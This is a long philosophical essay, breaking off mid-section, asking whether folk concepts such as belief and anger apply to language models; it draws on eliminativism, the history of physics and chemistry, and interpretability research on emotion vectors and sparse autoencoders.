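# Do language models trained on human text vindicate folk concepts?

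## What is a folk concept, and what would vindicate one?

A folk concept is an everyday category that people use without scientific training, such as heat, weed, belief or anger. Physics, chemistry and biology revised or dropped many of these categories, which is unsurprising, since human categories did not shape nature. But developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a huge amount of text, most of it written by people who often described one another by what they believed, wanted and felt. Everyday concepts may therefore describe the insides of a language model better than they described falling bodies or burning wood.

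A science of language models would vindicate a folk concept if it found something in the models that plays roughly the role the concept describes. A model that predicts the next line of an angry character presumably has to keep track of the character's anger, but this does not imply that the model is angry or in any state that works the way anger does.

### Folk psychology as a theory

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires, emotions and traits. For example, we might say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that such explanations rest on a theory, which people inherit from their culture instead of discovering it by introspection. The theory is hard to notice because the explanations come so easily. Philosophers now call this view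 the theory-theory. It holds that beliefs and desires are posits, much as electrons are. People don't observe them directly but infer them because they account for what others do.

The posits come with rough laws. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eliminative Materialism*, someone who desires X and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland 1981) lists several more. Anyone who fears that p desires that not-p. Anyone who hopes that p, and discovers that p, is pleased that p. Anyone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, unless confused or distracted.

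Churchland pointed out that these apparent platitudes have the same form as laws of physics. "Has a mass of n kilograms" needs a number to complete it, and the law that acceleration equals force divided by mass relies on a relation between numbers. Likewise, "believes that p" needs a proposition, and the folk laws rely on relations between propositions, such as entailment or contradiction. States such as belief and desire are called propositional attitudes because they have a proposition as their object. On Churchland's account, a word like "belief" gets its meaning from the whole network of laws it appears in, as "mass" does.

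Not everyone accepts the theory-theory, but little here depends on it. As *Eliminative Materialism* notes, a challenge to folk psychology needs only the weaker assumption that people have concepts of mental states and that those concepts assign properties to the states. In the common-sense view, a belief has typical causes and effects, and it is about something. A scientist can look for both properties in a brain or a computer program.

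### Light, demons and weeds

A new science can keep an old concept or discard it. When physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation, they changed almost everything people thought about light, but they did not conclude that light doesn't exist. This is retentive theory change, in which the new theory keeps the thing and revises its description. Theory change is eliminative when the concept turns out to refer to nothing. The concept of a demon was eliminated in this way, because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit. Eliminativism about the mind is the view that some states of folk psychology do not exist and will have no place in a mature science of mind. Churchland held this view about propositional attitudes, partly because other folk theories had such a poor record.

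Weeds, by contrast, are real plants. But what counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants, and the category doesn't match the groupings that matter to botany. Botanists drop the category but still accept that the plants exist. The philosopher William Ramsey proposed calling this outcome "kind dissolution" to distinguish it from the claim that a category's members do not exist.

Emotion may be a weed in this sense. *Eliminative Materialism* describes an argument by Paul Griffiths, who divided the everyday category into three: automatic reactions with an evolutionary basis, such as fear and anger; slower, more thoughtful states, such as jealousy and shame; and social constructions. Griffiths thought that very different mechanisms almost certainly produce them, and that psychology should therefore stop treating emotion as one kind. This reform would leave the category of anger intact.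 Critics reply that the standard is too strict, because memory and inference are also mixed categories and psychologists have no intention of giving them up.

The line between revising a concept and finding it empty is also blurred. W. V. O. Quine wondered in 1960 whether there was any real difference between explaining mental states as bodily states and repudiating them. Stephen Stich later argued that scientific psychology should stop classifying states by what they are about, which would be a large break with common sense. Yet if the states in such a psychology still had causes and effects much like those of beliefs, one could reasonably say that folk psychology was roughly right. Vindication is always approximate, and people who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about whether a concept has been vindicated.

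### How researchers look inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A language model predicting the next word after "To be or not to" should give most of the probability to "be". In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how developers train a network to make such predictions. In pretraining, they run the network over a body of text that often contains trillions of words, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction error. The trained network can then write by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the procedure. At this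 stage it continues text plausibly but answers questions unreliably. Post-training turns it into a chatbot using example conversations, rankings of its answers by human or AI judges, or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

Building a system this way does not mean that it only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason or believe anything. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks post-training. The fact that people wrote the training text also does not settle what a network learned in order to predict it. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out.

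Researchers examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each token and uses to produce its output. A list of a thousand numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, or as a vector, an arrow from the origin to that point. A mechanism called attention lets the list for one token draw on the lists for others, so the activations at "it" can carry information about which noun "it" refers to. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network encodes in its activations, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural or whether the speaker is annoyed. Researchers often look for a direction in the space that represents a feature.

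A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's activations. They might train it on activations from passages about angry people and passages about calm people, then test whether it can sort new passages. Success shows that the information is present, but researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses it. In steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model is running and watch how its output changes. They can also remove information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

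Both methods begin with a category that the experimenter already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of entries from a very long learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction on the list, and each f is a number for how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many entries at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. A researcher, or another model that learned from human text, then reads the passages on which one entry is strongest and names that entry, for example "apologies" or "legal contracts". This last step can introduce a folk concept, even though the list itself comes from the network.

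### Three grades of vindication

A language model could vindicate a folk concept in three grades: the model may represent the concept, one of its states may play the concept's causal role, or the generalisations of folk psychology may predict what the model does. These grades loosely follow a test that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set in 1987, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses in connection with AI systems. By that test, a psychology endorses belief and desire if it postulates states that have content and causal powers, and if common-sense generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of those states.

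A represented concept is one that the model uses to process text about something. Probes and autoencoders supply evidence that the information is present, and interventions supply evidence that the model relies on it. This is the least demanding grade. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that it leaves open which proposition a system represents and what attitude the system takes toward it. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, the system might hold it as a goal, as a belief about what will happen, or as a supposition for the sake of argument, and these call for very different responses.

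A realised state is a state of the model itself that plays the role the folk concept describes. The idea comes from David Lewis. *Psychophysical and Theoretical* defines a mental state as whatever has the right causal connections to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Lewis introduced the idea with a detective who can describe what the culprit must have done before anyone knows who the culprit is. In the same way, common sense describes what anger does and leaves science to find out which state does it. The definition doesn't require that state to be made of neurons. Some philosophers require more similarity to human inner workings before they will speak of belief or desire, and the dispute over whether models have beliefs is partly about whether that similarity is necessary.

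Prediction is the easiest grade to test, since it needs only transcripts. An observer treats the model as if it had beliefs, wants and moods, predicts what it will do next, and counts the successes. Many chatbot users already talk about models this way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats this habit as defeasible evidence about what our mental concepts mean. But good predictions do not guarantee a matching state inside the model. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. Folk psychology would predict its replies very well, even though the machine would contain nothing but the table. Real language models are not such tables, because their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. The example still shows that success at one grade does not always guarantee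 success at the grade below it.

### Anger, from representation to role

The folk concept of anger gives anger a fairly detailed role. People get angry when they think someone has wronged them or someone close to them. Angry people blame, speak sharply, want to retaliate and have less patience, even for things that have nothing to do with the offence. An apology helps calm them. Anger also lasts a while, so it makes sense to wait until the next day to answer an infuriating letter.

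There is good evidence that at least one model represents anger. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their own company, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the feeling should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed directions along which activations varied a lot in emotionally neutral text. This left one vector per emotion. The vector for "angry" raised the probability of tokens such as "rage" and "fury".

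Word association alone could explain that, so they also tried prompts that evoke an emotion without naming it. In one, a user complains that a coworker has been taking credit for the user's work and has just been promoted because of it. Across the prompts, the vectors matched the intended emotions just before the model began its reply. This makes sense given the training, because angry people write differently from contented ones, and a network that can tell them apart will predict the writing of both better. But the anger in the prompt is the user's, and the model could represent it without being angry, as a novelist can with a character's anger.

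The classic comparison is with a weather simulator, which represents rain without producing any. It has variables for rainfall and updates them as a front moves in. These variables have effects within the simulation, so increasing the rainfall makes the forecast flooding worse. Steering a model with an anger vector and getting angrier prose is, so far, a result of the same kind. It shows that the representation has causal effects inside the model, but leaves open whether the model is in a state that plays the role of anger in its own conduct.

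The comparison between anger and rain is limited, though, because rain makes things wet and computation can't. Anger mostly changes what someone says and chooses, and a chatbot also says things and makes choices. So although a simulator can only represent rain, a model that represents anger could also have a state that plays anger's role. Showing that it has one would take separate evidence that the state arises from how people treat the model and then changes how the model treats them.

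Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion vectors influence the model's behaviour while it is speaking as the assistant, a pattern they call "functional emotions". They also report that, unlike human emotions, the vectors follow whichever emotion matters at the current point in the text and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of anyone's mood, including the assistant's. The model can recover such a record by attending to earlier tokens, so the persistence that folk concepts attribute to moods might survive in an unfamiliar form. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about whether the model feels anything. Anyone who thinks that anger has to be felt will say that even a perfect match of causal roles would vindicate only part of the concept.

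To test whether a folk concept predicts a model's behavior, someone could insult the model for an hour, ask it for help with a spreadsheet, and check whether the help has become curt and grudging. They could then apologize and ask for help with another spreadsheet. Even if the model responded as a person would throughout, this would not establish that it has a state that plays the role of resentment. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain why in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, using anxiety as their case. In an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues, GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a clinical questionnaire after reading a story of trauma, and its score fell part of the way back after it read a relaxation text. But the training text of such a model includes questionnaires, clinical textbooks and first-person reports that describe how people respond in these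 situations, and the model could produce the whole pattern by extrapolating from them. Experiments on animals don't have this problem, because a rat that stops trying to escape electric shocks can't have learned to do so from descriptions of learned helplessness.

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had ruled out the possibility that the machines were extrapolating from their training text. They recommend inducing a state through the consequences of the machine's own actions, for instance with tools that keep failing, while nothing in the input names or describes the state. For anger, that would mean repeatedly obstructing the machine without using any angry words.

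Their criticism concerns psychiatry, where extrapolation from text is a rival explanation that researchers must rule out before claiming that machines share a process with patients. According to the argument from human text, however, training a network to extrapolate from what people write is what gives it states that work like theirs. Showing that a model's angry replies come from its training text therefore does not refute the argument. The open question is what the network computes when it extrapolates, and whether anything in that computation does for the model what anger does for a person.

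## Why did the physical sciences drop folk concepts?

Eliminativists expect scientists to abandon the concepts of belief and desire, as they abandoned other everyday ideas. People once assumed that the heavens turn around the earth every day, that a body's weight depends on nothing outside it, and that a moving object soon stops if nothing pushes it. Churchland used these examples to show that common sense contains theories, and that a theory can be wrong even when it feels like plain observation. Whether folk psychology is likely to fail too depends on why these ideas failed.

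### Motion without impetus

Imagine a curved tube lying flat on a table. Someone shoots a ball through it, and the ball rolls out of the far end. While the ball is inside, the wall keeps pushing it sideways with a force

F = mv²/r

where m is the ball's mass, v is its speed and r is the radius of the curve. The push ends at the opening. By Newton's laws, an object's velocity changes only while a force acts on it, so the ball leaves in a straight line.

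In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked university students to draw the path of a moving object in several situations. Over half of the students had striking misconceptions, including many who had taken physics courses. Many thought an object could follow a curved path with no external force acting on it. *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the study, likened such beliefs to a medieval theory in which a moving body acquires an "impetus" that keeps it going and gradually fades.

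Friction stops a box sliding across a floor, and the box slides further on a smoother one. Impetus still fits a good deal of experience, because the box seems to stop when it has used up whatever the push gave it. In Newton's physics, steady motion needs no cause. Physicists still multiply mass by velocity to get momentum, which is close to how some medieval scholars measured impetus, but momentum doesn't push an object along or fade by itself. One could call the change from impetus to momentum an elimination or a very heavy revision.

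It is also unclear whether the students were consulting a theory. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, showed people the curved-tube problem either in still pictures or in motion. Adults were better at picking out the natural path when they could see the ball move. Other psychologists have argued that people make up their answers from whatever the problem reminds them of, and sometimes add something like impetus afterwards to justify them. So people can be good at recognising how a ball moves even if they explain it badly. Someone might likewise predict a friend's behaviour well while being wrong about what goes on in the friend's head.

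### Burning without phlogiston

Phlogiston was a scholars' theory, not really a folk concept. Early eighteenth-century chemists held that all combustible materials contain this substance and release it when they burn. The theory explained a lot. According to the theory, charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston, and a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much. It also held that heating an ore with charcoal produces metal because phlogiston passes from the charcoal into the ore, and that metals are all shiny because they all contain phlogiston.

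Many metals get heavier when they turn to powder in a fire, although phlogiston theory implied that they should lose something. In the 1770s Antoine Lavoisier heated tin in a sealed vessel and found that the vessel and its contents weighed the same as before. When he opened it, air rushed in. The metal had taken something out of the air, which Lavoisier later named oxygen. Chemists concluded that phlogiston did not exist. They kept some of the old theory's groupings, such as burning with the rusting of metals and the breathing of animals, but now described all three as taking up oxygen.

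The everyday concept of fire fared differently. People say that both candles and the sun burn, but a candle flame has more in common with rusting than with the sun, which shines by nuclear fusion. Unlike demons, fires exist, and fire brigades still need the concept, but it groups unlike things, as the concept of a weed does.

Churchland thought that someone could easily have saved phlogiston, and that this was a problem for functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles. The main example in his 1981 paper is alchemy, which was also a scholars' theory. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits, one of which they called mercury. A defender of alchemy who had heard about atoms could redefine "ensouled by mercury" as a disposition to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with certain other substances. Plenty of things have that disposition, so the theory would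 then seem to be true. Churchland suspected that functionalists were protecting belief and desire in the same way.

Lewis's kind of definition does face this danger, but the danger is worst when the role consists of outward signs. The redefined mercury is little more than a name for being shiny and meltable, so it doesn't explain why metals have those properties. To show that "belief" is more than a name for a language model's outward behavior, researchers would have to find an internal state and show that altering it affects the model's other states and its answers as a change of belief should.

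### Heat, temperature and light

Physics kept the concept of temperature but separated it from two things that the everyday idea of "hot" mixes with it, which are how much heat a thing holds and how quickly it passes heat on. On a winter morning, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench because it draws heat out of the hand faster, though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the amount of heat by showing that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same.

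Scholars then explained heat as a weightless fluid called caloric, which flows from hot bodies to cold ones. A body should eventually run out of such a fluid. But in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the horses kept turning the machinery. Physicists later gave up caloric and treated heat as energy on the move. They kept temperature and explained it. For a simple gas,

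½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

where m is the mass of one molecule, ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds, k is a constant and T is the temperature measured from absolute zero. The new theory agrees with common sense that boiling water is hotter than tap water, and it also explains why the railing fools us.

The concept of light survived too, but physicists found that radio waves and X-rays are the same kind of thing as the light people see. The boundary around visible light comes mainly from what the human eye can detect. With both light and temperature, people had been tracking something real through their senses. Scientists kept that part and dropped the boundaries and comparisons that came from the human body.

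### Churchland's induction

*Eliminative Materialism* credits Churchland with an argument from this record:

1. Folk physics, folk biology, folk epidemiology and the like all turned out to be radically mistaken.
2. So folk theories generally turn out to be mistaken.
3. The mind is much more complex and difficult than anything those theories dealt with.
4. Therefore, folk psychology is very probably mistaken as well.

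Churchland's 1981 paper compares folk psychology to alchemy and to Aristotle's cosmology, but it doesn't set the argument out in this form. Most of its case concerns the faults of folk psychology itself. Churchland complained that folk psychology sheds almost no light on sleep, mental illness, learning, or how someone catches a fly ball on the run. He also argued that it had hardly improved since Sophocles, and that belief and desire had no clear place in the single account of human beings that physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were coming to form.

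Churchland also pointed out that folk psychology used to cover much more. People once literally attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have restricted psychological explanations to humans and the higher animals. This should worry anyone who wants to extend those explanations to a computer program, since people have applied them too widely before.

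Churchland's own conclusion was modest. The faults made folk psychology a serious candidate for elimination, and the facts so far supported nothing stronger.

### Is the induction any good?

In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) replied that a theory can be incomplete without being false. Folk psychology is mainly for explaining what people do, and there is no particular reason the same theory should explain sleep or muscular coordination. Scientists have often been wrong about what a theory ought to cover. Earlier theories had tried to explain why metals are shiny and easy to shape, along with how they form compounds, and critics of Lavoisier complained that his chemistry didn't explain the shininess or the ease of shaping. This reply seems to me to decisively answer the charge about sleep and fly balls, but it doesn't address the poor record of other folk theories.

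Horgan and Woodward also argued that folk psychology has changed over time. Europeans in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to explain behaviour by lasting character traits, while people in the twentieth century paid more attention to the situation and to unconscious motives. Psychologists have also built on everyday concepts. The theory of cognitive dissonance, for instance, concerns the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Theories that use belief-like and desire-like states have led to surprising predictions, and experiments have confirmed some of them. These confirmed predictions matter more than the fact that folk psychology inspired research, since alchemy also left chemists with useful techniques even though its theory was false.

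A better objection to the induction itself is that its first premise selects the failures. Horgan and Woodward pointed out that our ancestors, like us, judged that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died for lack of water. The theory behind such judgements has presumably changed little, if at all, in the past thousand years, yet nobody concludes that the judgements are probably false. Folk biologists wrongly counted whales as fish, but they could easily tell horses from wolves. The record looks better or worse depending on whether one counts whole theories, single concepts or everyday judgements, and nothing in the argument favours one way of counting over another.

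The third premise is also weaker than it looks. The mind is complicated, but people get far more practice at predicting one another than they ever had with planets or epidemics. If you wrongly assume that a friend isn't angry, you will probably find out by the end of the conversation. Still, this practice mostly corrects predictions, and the curved tube shows how people can keep a mistaken explanation while predicting correctly.

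Horgan and Woodward's last reply concerns the missing link to neuroscience. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event in the brain, although no strict laws match kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. If that is possible, people could have beliefs even if neuroscientists found no neat category corresponding to belief. Similarly, a network could have beliefs even if no single component looked like one. However, Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that some networks store information in a way that leaves no room for separate beliefs.

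The induction therefore gives us good reason to distrust the feeling that folk psychology is obviously true, though it is a poor basis for estimating how likely folk psychology is to be false.

### What the failed cases have in common

The path of a ball doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it, and metals combined with oxygen long before people had theories of burning. In both cases the structure was there first, and people then tried to describe it with concepts they had developed for other purposes, such as throwing spears or keeping warm. Sometimes the concepts fitted, but nothing about the ball or the metal made them fit.

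The induction carries over to a new subject only if the structure of that subject is also independent of human categories. Some subjects, such as chess, don't meet this condition. Physicists won't discover that there are no bishops in chess, because people made up the rules that bishops follow.

Churchland saw that artefacts are different. When an engineer builds a mousetrap or a calculator to a description and the device doesn't match, the device is at fault. Churchland complained that functionalists relied on such examples, which made folk psychology seem safer than it was. Nobody built the brain to match a description, and Churchland added that it did a great deal before anyone spoke, and that each person learns a language using abilities they already had. It would be odd if the basic workings of such an organ resembled sentences, as the propositional attitudes seem to.

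A language model is somewhere between the mousetrap and the brain. Its developers don't specify what its internal states should be, so they can't declare that one of them is a belief. But they train it on human writing from the start, so it has no stage before language. Churchland's reasons for doubting that the brain works in sentence-like states are therefore much weaker when applied to a language model, though this doesn't show that the model contains folk concepts.

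### Inherited concepts in the study of neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks have a similar worry about their own scientific concepts. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability examine a trained network's weights and activations to work out what it computes. People often call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it does not yet have agreed basic concepts and methods. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Sharkey (2025) argued that the field has always had a paradigm, taken from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of the mind through networks of simple units.

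Interpretability research inherited from neuroscience the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons. It also inherited methods. In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied neurons by finding which stimuli excited them most, and interpretability researchers now collect the passages that most strongly activate part of a model. Sharkey thought this inheritance was unfortunate because computational neuroscientists have made rather slow progress in understanding the brain.

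According to Sharkey, interpretability researchers have already had to change their minds once. From about 2012 to 2021 they concentrated on single neurons, but found that some responded to several unrelated things. They came to suspect that networks use overlapping directions in activation space to represent more features than they have neurons. From 2022 they tried to separate these directions, mainly with sparse autoencoders. By June 2025 Sharkey thought this second approach was in crisis too.

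*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists seven anomalies. The most basic is that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Another is that the features researchers find depend on how long they make the autoencoder's list. A short list might have one entry for anger, while a longer list might have separate entries for road rage, moral outrage and irritation. The short list misses distinctions, but the entries on the long list may split further in an even longer one. A general entry can also fail to activate in cases that a narrower entry covers, so the entry for anger might not respond to road rage. This makes it hard to say which list, if any, gives the network's own categories.

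Another anomaly is that some features seem to need more than one dimension, as a circle of points for the days of the week would, and researchers have no general way to tell where one such feature ends and another begins. The approach also doesn't explain why features are arranged as they are, or what it means for a representation to span several layers. Finally, autoencoders have had mixed results on practical tasks.

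Sharkey suggested taking apart the weights instead of the activations. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the aim is to write it as a sum

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ

in which each part is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few parts for any given input. One part might store the fact that the sky is blue. Researchers should then be able to remove it without affecting the model's output on a text about tax law. A feature would be whatever property of the input sets off one of these mechanisms. Sharkey expected this to prevent endless splitting, because the parts have to add up to the original weights, but conceded that the existing methods were not yet robust enough to show it.

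Adam Shai, replying to the post, was more pessimistic about the inherited framework. Because experiments on artificial networks are easy, unlike those on brains, Shai took the limited progress with networks as weak evidence that the framework itself is wrong. Shai also doubted that the proposed remedy departed much from that framework. Shai replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of Sharkey's argument, and it read almost as well. Sharkey answered that the post had never called the method a new paradigm, and that current ideas were probably closer to the right ones than Shai believed.

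Shai's rewriting shows that a new definition of "feature" isn't enough, since people who decompose activations can also define features by mechanisms. Experiments would have to test whether weights are a better place to look than activations. The comparison with folk physics is imperfect, because connectionists originally developed some of the inherited ideas for artificial networks.

Sharkey and Shai's dispute is about concepts that scientists devised, such as "feature" and "representation", rather than folk psychology. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim come closer to everyday language when they argue that people need new words to understand AI systems. A network could turn out to have no features in the current sense and still have states that work like beliefs, just as physicists kept the concept of temperature after they dropped caloric.

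The dispute does affect the evidence, though. When researchers say that a model represents anger, they usually mean they have found a direction or an autoencoder entry for it. If they give up the current notion of a feature, they will have to describe such findings differently. But adding the anger vector to Claude's activations would still change what it writes, and a better theory would have to explain why.

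## Why might training on human text change the outcome?

What people write depends partly on their moods, beliefs and aims. According to the argument from human text, folk concepts are therefore roughly true of chatbots trained on this writing.

### The argument in seven steps

1. In pretraining, developers adjust a network to reduce its prediction error on a huge body of text.
2. People wrote most of that text, and their moods, beliefs and aims affected what they wrote.
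3. A network that infers these causes from the earlier part of a text can therefore predict the rest better than a network that ignores them.
4. Training produces networks that do infer them.
5. The variables that these networks compute match folk concepts such as anger and belief.
6. When such a network writes as a chatbot, the same variables shape what the chatbot says and does, in roughly the way that anger or belief shapes what a person says and does.
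7. Therefore, folk concepts are roughly true of the chatbot.

Step 1 describes how developers build a language model. Step 3 follows mathematically from step 2, as long as the earlier text contains some clue to its causes. The other premises are empirical. Step 2 is about people, and eliminativists would reject its wording, since they deny that people have beliefs. Steps 4 to 6 are about networks, and only experiments on networks can establish them. If steps 4 and 5 are true, a network represents folk concepts, but it realises the states those concepts describe only if step 6 is also true. Even then, step 7 follows only if we accept Lewis's view that whatever plays the role of anger is anger.

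### How tracking a mood lowers the loss

The usual measure of prediction error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ q(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Over many texts, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies.

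Imagine a dialogue in which one speaker is angry or calm with equal chance and stays that way throughout. Each reply is hostile with probability 0.8 if the speaker is angry and 0.1 if the speaker is calm. A network that ignores the mood can do no better than give hostility the average probability, 0.45. Its cost per reply is

−0.45 log₂ 0.45 − 0.55 log₂ 0.55 ≈ 0.99 bits

A network that tracked the mood would have an average loss of about 0.72 bits per reply for an angry speaker and 0.47 for a calm one, or 0.60 overall. This is about 0.40 bits per reply lower than the loss of a network that didn't track the mood.

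The network can't observe the mood, but it can infer it from what the speaker has already said. If the first reply is hostile, the chance that the speaker is angry rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.45 ≈ 89%

and the chance that the second reply will be hostile rises to 72%. If the first reply is civil, the chance of a hostile second reply falls to 23%. A network that makes this inference pays about 0.81 bits for the second reply. So a single earlier reply already gives it nearly half of what knowing the mood would save, and a longer conversation would give it more.

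Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, generalised this reasoning. They assumed that hidden concepts c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. The best prediction then averages over the possible concepts:

p(next | context) = Σ p(next | c) p(c | context)

They proved that, under certain conditions, a network that predicts perfectly will have final-layer activations f of roughly the form

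f(context) ≈ A [log p(c | context)] + b

The square brackets hold a list with one entry for each possible combination of concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b is a constant. The activations would therefore be a fixed mixture of how likely each combination is, given the text so far. One condition is that the text must leave almost no doubt about which concepts produced it. In the dialogue above, a single hostile reply still leaves an 11% chance that the speaker is calm, so the result would apply only to longer exchanges.

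The theorem supports step 4, although real networks don't predict perfectly. It can't support step 5, because it assumes that human-interpretable concepts generate the text. The same algebra works for any other hidden variables that generate the text.

### Other variables that predict as well

A network could get the same loss on the dialogue without having anything like a concept of anger. It could count the hostile and civil replies and apply a formula to the two totals. After one hostile reply, the formula would give a 72% chance of another, exactly as before. Any variable that predicts equally well gets the same loss, whether or not it matches the folk concept.

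The network could also group speakers differently. Suppose that half of the speakers in the "angry" group are drunk rather than angry, and that drunk people are hostile as often as angry ones. Separating the two groups would not improve the network's predictions. It might end up with a single variable for belligerence, and a researcher who tested that variable on angry speakers might well label it "anger".

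More varied text narrows the options. An apology tends to calm an angry person but does little for a drunk one, so a network can better predict what people say after apologies if it distinguishes anger from drunkenness. It also predicts better if it learns that angry people blame others and may still be angry in the next chapter. Most of anger's folk role leaves traces like these in text, which seems to be the best reason to expect step 5 to hold, at least approximately.

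But the loss doesn't reward learning any part of the role that leaves no trace in text. It also rewards learning distinctions that aren't part of the folk concept, such as the difference between an angry tweet and an angry letter from a solicitor. A network might have dozens of variables for different kinds of angry writing and no single variable that covers them all.

### Two routes from minds to models

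Text could teach a network about minds in two ways. First, people describe minds in folk terms. If a novelist writes that Emma was furious with her brother, a network that has to continue the novel needs to predict what furious people do in novels. By this description route, a network would learn the folk theory of anger even if the theory were false of people, just as it would learn about phlogiston from old chemistry books.

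Second, minds produce text. Whatever is happening in a furious person's head shapes the email they write, even if the email never mentions anger. A network would learn through this production route about the real causes of what people write, whether or not common sense has names for them.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a version of the production route. They hold that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for instance, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. These relations affect what people write, so text contains clues to them. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape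 of a many-dimensional system from a series of single measurements. Text might likewise preserve a good deal of the structure of thought.

They accept that only examining how a model's internal states relate to one another can show whether training on text recovers this structure. Steps 1 to 3 therefore give a reason to look for folk concepts in a network, but can't show that the network has them.

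### If eliminativists are right about people

If folk psychology is roughly true of people, both routes produce roughly the same result. A researcher who finds something like anger in a network can't tell which route produced it, and for most purposes it doesn't matter.

Suppose common-sense psychology is radically false, a possibility Paul Feyerabend suggested in 1963, according to *Eliminative Materialism*. The description route would still teach a network about beliefs and desires. Novelists give their characters beliefs and desires and make them act accordingly, so folk psychology is true of those characters by stipulation, much as bishops move diagonally in chess. The network would also learn storytellers' habits. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) suggests, based on a literature review, that models pick up conventions such as the underdog and the neat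 resolution.

A chatbot that had learned to behave like such characters could follow the laws of folk psychology more closely than people do. Folk concepts could then apply to the chatbot but not to the person using it. Finding beliefs in the chatbot would vindicate the concept of belief for chatbots but would not be evidence that people have beliefs.

On the production route, the network's most useful variables would instead be those of the correct theory of human behaviour, whatever it is. Researchers would find variables that had no everyday names and predicted people's writing better than any labels for beliefs and desires. In a milder case, the variables would be refined versions of the folk ones. Chalmers thinks this quite possible and suggests researchers may have to design more precise categories of attitude, much as philosophers already replace belief with degrees of belief.

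Both things could happen in the same network, because it has to predict what people say about Alice as well as what Alice writes. It might have one variable for what people call anger and another for what makes people write angrily.

### Testing the two routes with gambles

People's choices about money provide a partial test, since people act differently from how they expect others to act. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles. A rational chooser, in the simplest sense, picks the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. This rule resembles a numerical version of the folk law that people do what they believe will get them what they want.

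People's real choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule and 0.61 with the real choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had done.

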